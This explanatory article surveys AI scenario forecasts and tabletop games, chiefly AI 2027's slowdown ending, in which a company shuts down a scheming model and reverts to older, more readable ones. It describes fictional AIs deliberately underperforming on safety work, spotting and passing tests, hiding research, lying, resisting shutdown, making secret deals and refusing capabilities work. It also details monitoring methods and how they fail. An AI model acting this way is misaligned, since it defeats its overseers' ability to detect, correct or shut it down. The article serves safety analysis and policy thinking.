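# Scenario exercises in which developers return to older AI models after finding misalignment

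## What a scenario exercise is and what reverting to an older model means

A scenario exercise works through a possible future step by step, as a written story or a game, so that people can think about hard decisions before they face them. In some exercises about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a company finds that its newest model is working against it, withdraws that model and returns to an earlier one. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and puts Agent-3 back to work.

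### Forecasts, games and plans

Planners used stories and games long before anyone applied them to AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis to the 1960s and Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND. The oil company Shell later made the method famous in business when it came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Armed forces had long trained officers with wargames, and by the 1960s analysts were also using them to play out nuclear catastrophes.

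A scenario forecast is a written, dated story of how events could unfold, offered as a concrete prediction or as one possible future. The writers choose every move, including the AI's. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They first finished the bleak ending, in which OpenBrain keeps racing and humanity does not survive. They added the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome, choosing the events they thought most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point. The return to Agent-3 is therefore in the story because the writers were looking for a way for humans to stay in control, and it is not evidence that a real company would do the same. The writers do not recommend the ending as a roadmap, although they do think slowing down is the better of the two choices.

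A tabletop exercise, also called a wargame, is a facilitated game in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and decide what to do as a crisis develops. The designers set the opening situation and the rules. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run, players represent states such as China and developers such as Alphabet or Baidu. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND game called Robot Insurgency, in which players form a committee of the US National Security Council and must advise the President after rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. A game in which everyone plays a government official can show officials advising or ordering a company to return to an older model, but it cannot show whether the company would have done so by itself.

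No single author controls the outcome of a game, which is an advantage. But the players have nothing real at stake, and a person playing the role of a superhuman AI has only human intelligence. Games and written scenarios also inform each other. For example, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A written scenario can also be a plan. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its *AI 2027* scenario with *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan urges the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the ground rule is that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. An American developer's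 actions in such a story therefore reflect what the writers think is wise more than what they expect to happen.

### Models, their goals and their reasoning

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at the tasks it practises. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In *AI 2027*, for instance, Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2, a file of about three terabytes, in under two hours, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival DeepCent then runs the model for its own research. A developer can return to an older model only if it kept that model's weights, and switching off the newer model does not get rid of it if a copy exists elsewhere.

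Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it. OpenBrain, for example, keeps Agent-3 in-house and runs 200,000 copies of it to write code. The distinction matters in the story because OpenBrain has promised to share its models with a British government institute before deployment but defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute learns nothing about models used only in-house.

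The progress multiplier measures the value of this in-house work. It is how many times faster a company's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier counts only gains from better training methods, not gains from buying more chips.

Misalignment means that a model's goals or dispositions differ from those its developer intended. Agent-3, for example, learned in training to do what looks good to OpenBrain, so it flatters its users and covers up evidence of failure. A model is adversarially misaligned if it knows that its aims differ from its developer's and works against the developer to achieve them. Agent-4 fits this description because it deliberately underperforms on the small share of safety research that might expose it. Such a model has a reason to pass tests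 for misalignment, which a model like Agent-3 may fail without trying to defeat. OpenBrain's fallback, Agent-3, is itself misaligned. The last model that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as "mostly aligned" is Agent-2.

Much then depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out in ordinary language before it answers or acts. In a real case that *AI 2027* recounts, OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system partly because the words "let's hack" appeared in its chain of thought. Neuralese is the story's name for reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read, and Agent-3 is the first OpenBrain model to use it.

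Neuralese is attractive because it lets a model carry more information from one reasoning step to the next. A conventional language model reasoning through many steps has to pass its intermediate results through tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number inside the model. With neuralese, the model feeds a list of several thousand such numbers back into its own early layers, so it may transmit over 1,000 times more information at each step. Researchers at Meta implemented the idea in 2024, but as far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew in April 2025, no leading company had built it into its best models. However, neuralese reduces monitorability, which is how much people can learn about a model's aims and plans by reading its reasoning.

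Switching Agent-3 back on does not give OpenBrain a model whose thoughts people can read, because Agent-3 already thinks in neuralese. To get one, the company has to return to an even older model.

### What counts as a reversion

Reversion means withdrawing a newer model and using an earlier model, or an earlier kind of model, in its place.

Reverting to an older model can take two forms. A developer can restart an older model by running its stored weights again, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, or return to an older design by training a new model with an earlier, more readable architecture. The first can be a step towards the second. When OpenBrain's safety team first argues for putting Agent-4 "on ice", it wants the company to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a new system that is transparent and trustworthy, even if less capable.

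Several other responses to a dangerous model resemble reverting. In a training pause, the developer stops building the next model but keeps using the current one. *AI 2040* is built around a pause. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two powers stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human minds, then use those AIs for roughly a decade to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Retraining changes the newest model without replacing it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 as a compromise that would let research continue at almost full speed. A developer can also run the model under restrictions. At the start of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating and forces them to write to each other in English. Agent-4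 is still doing the company's research, so OpenBrain has not yet reverted.

Deleting a model, which means destroying every copy of the weights that the developer holds, is a separate decision from reverting. A company can revert and keep the withdrawn model in storage, or delete a model without replacing it. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has close American competitors and Agent-4 resists being shut down. DeepCent, which has stolen a copy of Agent-4, freezes the systems it derived from that copy but keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. Shutting down all AI also differs from reverting, because it would remove the replacement too. The story comes close to this when a treaty switches off about 90% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028.

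That scenario also includes the withdrawal of a model without a return to an older one. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4, and Elara-3, the current flagship model of a rival company, Elaris Labs, takes over the leading role in American research. Elara-3 reasons in neuralese too. Nobody restarts Agent-3, because tests suggest that it may also be misaligned.

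Safer-1, which OpenBrain trains in the slowdown ending after turning against Agent-4, is the hardest case for the definition. It is the company's newest model, but it is much weaker than Agent-4, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with 70. It counts as a reversion of the second form because of its design. OpenBrain builds it on the pretraining of Agent-2 (pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training) and removes the neuralese, so that people can again follow the model's reasoning in English. Safer-1 therefore lacks a feature of the withdrawn model, works the way earlier models did, and takes over the withdrawn model's job. A smaller model that still reasoned in neuralese would not count, because otherwise any company that trained a smaller system would be reverting.

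Safer-1 fits the other half of the definition less neatly, because a model that helps train its replacement has not quite left service. According to a note in the scenario, OpenBrain enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for people to manage unaided. The training takes place in October 2027, so Agent-4 may have helped before its shutdown, although the story describes the shutdown first. Safer-1 still counts as a reversion despite Agent-4's help.

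The same test applies to proposals outside the stories. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), reassess, and perhaps start some training runs over with a different architecture. Halting is a pause, and starting over would be a reversion only if developers went back to an earlier architecture and the resulting model replaced one already in use.

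### Five conditions

For a reversion to work as the stories depict it, five things have to be true.

1. People find the misalignment, and believe the evidence, in time. OpenBrain's first evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and its leaders hesitate.
2. The people in charge decide to step back. In *AI 2027* a committee of company and government representatives does so by six votes to four, with DeepCent only two months behind.
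3. The model does not prevent its own withdrawal. Kokotajlo, in his comments on the AI Futures Project's later scenario, admits as a flaw of the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".
4. The older model is safe enough to trust and useful enough to do the work. These two demands pull against each other, because a developer that goes further back to escape suspicion also gives up more capability.
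5. People can manage the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains after the misaligned model has been withdrawn. Stolen or escaped copies of the weights belong here, and so do rival developers who never slowed down.

Failing to meet any one condition can undo success at the others. In the 2026 scenario, the American government meets the first two conditions, but Agent-4 has arranged for its own theft before the order to terminate it arrives.

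Only one of the main exercises clearly includes a reversion to an older model, and it is a story whose writers decided everything that happens.

| Exercise | Date | Format | Does a reversion occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Scenario forecast with two endings | Yes, in both forms, in the slowdown ending; no in the race ending |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Early 2026 | Scenario forecast | No; a rival's current model takes over |
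| The AI Futures Project's games | About 25 before April 2025, with more since | Tabletop exercise | Unknown |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Report of October 2025 | Tabletop exercise, four runs | Unknown |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | September 2020 to July 2024 | Tabletop exercise, 43 games | Unknown; not among the twelve recurring storylines |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Recommended plan in scenario form | Unknown; the plan centres on a pause |

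## How AI 2027's slowdown ending depicts the reversion

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from Agent-4 back to Agent-3, then to Safer-1, and then to superintelligence between October 2027 and April 2028. The race ending is the same until a committee vote in October 2027, so the events that first make people suspicious of Agent-4 happen in both.

### Two misaligned models

OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027, using two advances from research by thousands of copies of Agent-2. The advances are neuralese and a new training loop. In the loop, a model uses a lot of computing power to work out better answers than it could normally give, and a new model then learns to reach those answers quickly. Agent-3 codes as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It first raises OpenBrain's progress multiplier to 4, and the multiplier reaches 10 by June and 25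 by August.

Agent-3's misalignment comes from the order of its training. OpenBrain first succeeds in training it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then trains the model on long, difficult tasks and rewards success, which gradually distorts what the model counts as honest. Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes makes up data. The honesty training reduces these incidents, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying. The model is reliably honest only where its trainers can check the answer, as in well-defined machine learning problems. Agent-3 mostly does what people tell it to do, gives little thought to its long-term goals, and is not plotting against anyone.

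Agent-4, which arrives in September, starts as a copy of Agent-3 and undergoes much more training of the same kind. Copies of Agent-3 help grade it, but they understand its neuralese no better than people understand Agent-3's. The training produces a model whose goals are to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what people want. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

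AI 2027 attributes these aims to the copies as a group. A single copy of Agent-4 does not mind being switched off, because that happens constantly during research, but the collective tries to preserve itself. It sees no need to escape from its data centre. If it keeps looking trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

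### The case against Agent-4

Agent-3 finds the first sign of trouble when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. The noise should make the copies worse at their work, but some get better at certain alignment tasks (research on giving AI systems the intended goals). This makes sense if Agent-4 has been subtly sabotaging this work and the noise disrupts the sabotage more than the underlying skill. Agent-4 had anticipated such a test and deliberately did badly on some unrelated tasks too, so that its alignment work would not stand out. However, it guessed wrong about which tasks would be used for comparison.

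The second sign comes from probes, which are detectors trained to recognise internal activity associated with bad behaviour. They show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often, sometimes while working on unrelated tasks. But Agent-4 does safety research, so it has good reason to think about both subjects some of the time, and the probes are prone to false alarms.

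Other tests find no sign of misalignment in Agent-4. OpenBrain stages situations that tempt it to misbehave, but these are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them as tests and behaves well. The safety team also deliberately builds misaligned models and finds that the company's methods would neither fix them nor reliably detect them. This is a good reason to distrust Agent-4's clean test results, but it isn't evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

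The safety team has a suspicious pattern but no proof. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that OpenBrain would not have caught the scheming at all, since Agent-4 is already better than people at the relevant work. Both endings assume that OpenBrain is lucky enough to notice the signs. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity by this point, which makes it awkward to remove. When the safety team asks to go back to Agent-3, OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate because DeepCent is so close behind.

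### From the leaked memo to the shutdown

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already worried about how powerful OpenBrain has become, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee that includes government employees and company leaders.

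The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending and 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, a difference of two members' votes.

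Agent-4 remains in place after the vote. OpenBrain first locks the Agent-4 copies' shared memory, so half a million copies can no longer coordinate easily and have to message each other on Slack, a workplace chat program. They also have to keep up old lies, and many have to invent new ones. Weaker models, which are fast enough to read everything on Slack, help OpenBrain's alignment team find these lies. The team then uses the lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier lie detectors because they produced so many false alarms.

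OpenBrain, which previously had about ten people working on alignment, also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They re-examine Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about that research.

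The isolated versions of Agent-4 all give the simplest excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for humans, and support it with explanations nobody can understand. But the questioners are experts and press for details. No version knows what the others have answered, so their lies contradict each other. The team then runs the new lie detector over Agent-4's earlier statements and begins to uncover the truth. Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, and humans can understand its discoveries. It hid them so that it could use them to align the next model to itself.

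OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after researchers find proof of its misalignment. AI 2027 says this evidence was enough for the company's leaders and would have been "far more than enough" for most people. The committee had voted to slow down on suspicion alone, and the slowdown gave researchers the means to find proof. Leaders who insisted on proof before slowing down might never have got it, because in the race ending Agent-4 responds to the scare by being more careful.

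AI 2027 describes the restart in one sentence, in which OpenBrain reboots older models such as Agent-3 to continue the work. Agent-4 does nothing to prevent any of this, which Kokotajlo later acknowledged as a flaw in the scenario.

### Agent-3 is a stopgap

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, doesn't mention the company's return to Agent-3, a safer, older model, when he retells this ending in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. He says the company slows down a bit and switches to a safer way of building AI.

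Agent-3's return can last only a few weeks, because the vote, the investigation, the shutdown and the training of Safer-1 all take place in October. Agent-3 is a capable worker that is not scheming against the company, but it is a poor choice for anything longer. People cannot read its neuralese, and they cannot rely on it to tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that only looks right. AI 2027 says in a note to the race ending that trusting Agent-3's research too much was part of how OpenBrain got into trouble.

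The model OpenBrain builds on, Safer-1, is newly trained. OpenBrain's enlarged safety team explores dozens of research ideas and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. They make Safer-1 think in English, as the AIs of 2025 did, and they avoid training its thoughts to look nice, since that could teach it to hide its real reasoning. They also add programs that paraphrase its thoughts, which makes it harder for the model to hide messages in its exact wording. For large tasks, one copy makes the plan, another explains it, and a third carries it out.

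Safer-1 is also misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it in largely the same environment as Agent-4, and that environment still encourages deception and power-seeking. Unlike with Agent-4, however, people can generally follow what Safer-1 is thinking, so they would soon notice any substantial plot. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a LessWrong post that reproduces one of the scenario's explanatory boxes, calls this arrangement "misaligned but controlled". AIs still do most of the thinking and all of the coding, but people read and debate the experiment reports because they do not fully trust the AIs.

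OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with an earlier model and then with Safer-1, both of which are also misaligned. OpenBrain becomes safer because it can monitor Safer-1's reasoning. Returning to an earlier model helps mainly because the earlier design makes this monitoring possible.

Safer-1's reasoning is readable, but it multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Each month, OpenBrain therefore makes about four years' less progress, measured at the pace of research without AI, than it would have made with Agent-4. OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 in August, when Agent-3 was still its best model, so the switch to Safer-1 leaves the company slightly slower than it was before Agent-4.

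### How OpenBrain regains its lead

OpenBrain has spent October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, and DeepCent has not slowed down. In November the President acts to protect the American lead, using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government wide powers over private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to it. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The sale is compulsory, but the rivals' leaders agree to accept token payments and not to sue in exchange for places in the merged project.

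The slowdown ending puts a small committee of executives and officials in charge of nearly all American work on advanced AI. A few of its members fantasise about taking over the world, and they could try to train the models to be secretly loyal to them. Safer-1's readable reasoning makes that harder to hide, because it exposes planted loyalties as well as the model's own schemes. The committee also requires all its members to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave, and lets them see the logs of one another's conversations with the models.

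By December, DeepCent's AIs have roughly caught up with OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and American cyberattacks slow the Chinese company by about 25%. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a treaty but don't sign one, because neither government trusts the other to keep it.

Safer-2 follows in January 2028. Hundreds of alignment researchers have joined the project, and they use Safer-1 as a testbed. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, compare them with the Spec, and try again. They produce many misaligned models before they find a method that rewards the right goals and not just the appearance of them. Safer-2 is aligned, its thoughts are readable, and it is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain has taken about three months to recover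 the capability it gave up.

DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is also misaligned. It cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that looks promising to everyone involved but fails.

In February, OpenBrain's Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. It is better than top human experts at nearly every mental task, but people can no longer fully follow its reasoning. The researchers rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and allow Safer-3 to design its successor. Safer-4 arrives in April. It is far more intelligent than any human in every field, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments meant to show it is safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The risky decision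 turns out well in the story, though it could be seriously disputed how safe it would be to move from Safer-1 to Safer-4.

| Date | OpenBrain's newest model | Progress multiplier | Readable reasoning? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Yes | Mostly |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 25 by August | No | No, but not adversarial |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50, rising to 70 | No | No, and adversarial |
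| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | Yes | No |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About the level of Agent-4 in October | Yes | Yes |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | Not fully | Researchers judge it safe enough |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | Not given | Not stated | Yes, but researchers cannot be sure |

OpenBrain never gets rid of the misaligned Chinese model, DeepCent-2. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers a deal. The two AIs agree that DeepCent-2 will receive a share of the resources in space, and they present their governments with a peace treaty that hides this bargain from China. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. To enforce the treaty, the AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Around 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs have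 planned for years topples the Chinese government, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

The slowdown ending is the hopeful one, but only a few people keep control in it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### What happens if Agent-4 stays

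In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't change Agent-4's goals. By November 2027 Agent-4 has built Agent-5, whose one purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain still uses its older models as monitors, but Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent AI. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outmatched. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals, and in 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public. America and China fill special economic zones with robot factories under AI direction. In 2029 the two countries sign a treaty and replace their AIs with a shared successor, also named Consensus-1, that is supposed to serve both peoples. The treaty is a sham because both parent AIs are misaligned in this ending.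 In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### How the writers regard the slowdown ending

According to the scenario's introduction, the slowdown ending went through several iterations. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a version in which people would still be safe if two or three months turned out to be too little time to solve alignment. They could not make it realistic, because a longer delay needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to justify. The slowdown is short because the team could not find a believable way to lengthen it, which is itself worrying. It does not mean they think a few months would normally be enough.

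Lifland gave two further reasons for including a good outcome. The team wanted to know what success would look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the good ending depends on humanity being luckier than it should be at several points, Lifland agreed. He said all the authors would at least accept that the people in the story could not be very confident of success. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

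Neither the scenario nor the interview gives a probability for the slowdown branch. Filan understood that the team thought the race ending more likely, and Lifland did not dispute this, saying only that the authors hold different exact probabilities. The odds of the branch's exact plot must be small. Lifland explained that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the biggest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goals that the AIs develop. Where the story branches, the writers compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

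*AI 2027* also says, in a note beside the branching point, that later policy recommendations would be "quite different" from either ending, and those in *AI 2040* are. The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence six months after Agent-4 is shut down. In *AI 2040*, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

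AI 2027's writers have revised their forecasts more than once. In April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They moved those dates back during 2025. By January 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Their estimates then began to shorten. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in August.

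The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the level of Agent-4, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The writers therefore once again expect developers to reach the story's decision point at about the time they first chose for it, though the revisions do not change how likely the slowdown ending is relative to the race ending.

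## What players do in tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* scripts OpenBrain's return to Agent-3. In a tabletop exercise, players would have to make that choice themselves while others at the table tried to overtake or deceive them. If players often made it, that would be some reason to think a real company might. But no published account of the main exercises describes players replacing a misaligned model with an older one. Most games have no published account, and in several of the best-documented ones, returning to an older model would have done little good.

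### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project's game seems the most likely to produce a reversion, because it starts from the same story. Parzival's *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a session in Munich, quotes the designers' description of the game. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and runs its own version. The designers start there because it is the last period they can forecast with any confidence. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

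This opening already makes going back to an older model less attractive. If the American company withdraws its AI, the Chinese copy keeps running. If the company instead builds a more advanced model, finds it misaligned and returns to the April model, its rival has that model too.

According to the designers, most runs end with superintelligence. The AI is sometimes aligned with human intentions and sometimes misaligned. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The designers do not mention anyone withdrawing a model.

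One version starts later, in January 2028, with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Its listed roles are the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Players do whatever their characters would realistically do, so a safety team could ask for an older model, as OpenBrain's safety team does, and the company's leaders could agree.

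Players would have to decide quickly, because each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the scenario. OpenBrain's month-long retreat would fit into a single turn.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one session with about a dozen people. Other participants played the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity, so it would have a clear motive to resist being withdrawn.

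Because dice set the AI's goals, players can mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one. This mistake can't arise in *AI 2027*, where the reader knows that Agent-4 is misaligned. In one game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever they tried to test its capabilities, it said it was deliberately underperforming, which they took as a sign of misalignment. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. If the Western players had gone back to an older model, they would have removed an aligned AI.

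AI players have also chosen to slow AI development themselves. In one game, every AI was misaligned, and the AIs refused to build much more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In another, the Trump administration had taken over the leading company, and the American AI refused to do any more work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's project. A company facing such a refusal might want its previous model back because the new one won't do the work, whether or not the new one is dangerous.

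### A pause that worked and a treaty that failed

Two of the AI Futures Project's later games had similar rules but opposite results. In one, with a premise close to that of *AI 2040*, the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

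In the other game, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, so it had little to offer an American side that did not want to stop. It could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

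The American companies' safety tests did not catch the misaligned AI. They mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided because it kept to some ethical limits while seeking power. It was also very persuasive. Once AI advisers became indispensable, every important person had one, and the AIs used disagreements between people to get their way. People under their influence could then rewrite the document that set out how the AI should behave. A company in that position would be taking its model's advice into account when discussing whether to withdraw it.

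At one point, the leading company's AIs made up slightly more than half of all the AIs running worldwide. Withdrawing them would have been a major step, and whoever did it would have needed something else to do their work.

These two games are suggestive, but the contrast between them comes largely from the set-up. The designers chose which government would be wise, and that choice largely determined whether a pause was possible. The humans who won did so by pausing, and the account of their victory does not mention a return to an older model.

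In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, a player described a game that came closer to a withdrawal. In the scenario, the rise to superhuman AI took one year. Company leaders deployed models without safety evaluations to stay competitive. The players knew that alignment had at least partly failed, but the demonstrations were mostly noise. They ended up making one company destroy itself and taking over half of another company's safety team.

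The commenter thought this was a good move because it reduced the pressure to race and alarmed everyone else. But it came too late, because by then people contributed so little to safety research that the extra staff hardly helped. The players had removed a developer, which is more drastic than removing a model, and the commenter does not mention any older system taking over.

### Games that borrow the format

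Other groups have adapted the format or built something similar. In September 2025 Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, brought 19 leaders of the animal movement together in Warsaw to play four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029. *AGI Animals Wargame*, the organisers' account, describes how the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed and the two countries were close to war by the final turn.

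In one game run for animal advocates, vegan employees of a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until American companies announced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. That made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, worried staff and a whistleblower help to bring about the slowdown. Staff may have much less power to make a company step back once its AIs can do their jobs, although a single game is weak evidence of when that would happen.

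The Endgame, a larger game by D. Scott Phoenix, had a test run in Berkeley in early 2026. About 40 people played three rounds, mostly in teams of three that represented companies, governments, investors and the public. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), a game designer who took part complains that nothing limited what a team could do in a turn. If OpenAI's players wanted to release a model, they just declared it. They could presumably have declared a return to an older model too, though there is no report that anyone did. Without a limit on computing power or money, they would have risked only the game master's disapproval. Some players were not sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model. A developer would be dealing with a misaligned model only in the first case.

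### Exercises for governments

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises put officials in charge after the best time to revert to an older model has passed. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking control of factories, and they do not communicate with anyone.

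Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups, with one group of 11 made up entirely of officials and another group of 12 including only one.

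The players first wanted to find out who had attacked. An attack by China might call for military preparations around Taiwan, but one by rogue AI agents would call for rapid cooperation with China, and the players did not think they could do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

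Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to fight back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could. Some suggested capturing versions of the AI for study, perhaps with help from AI companies.

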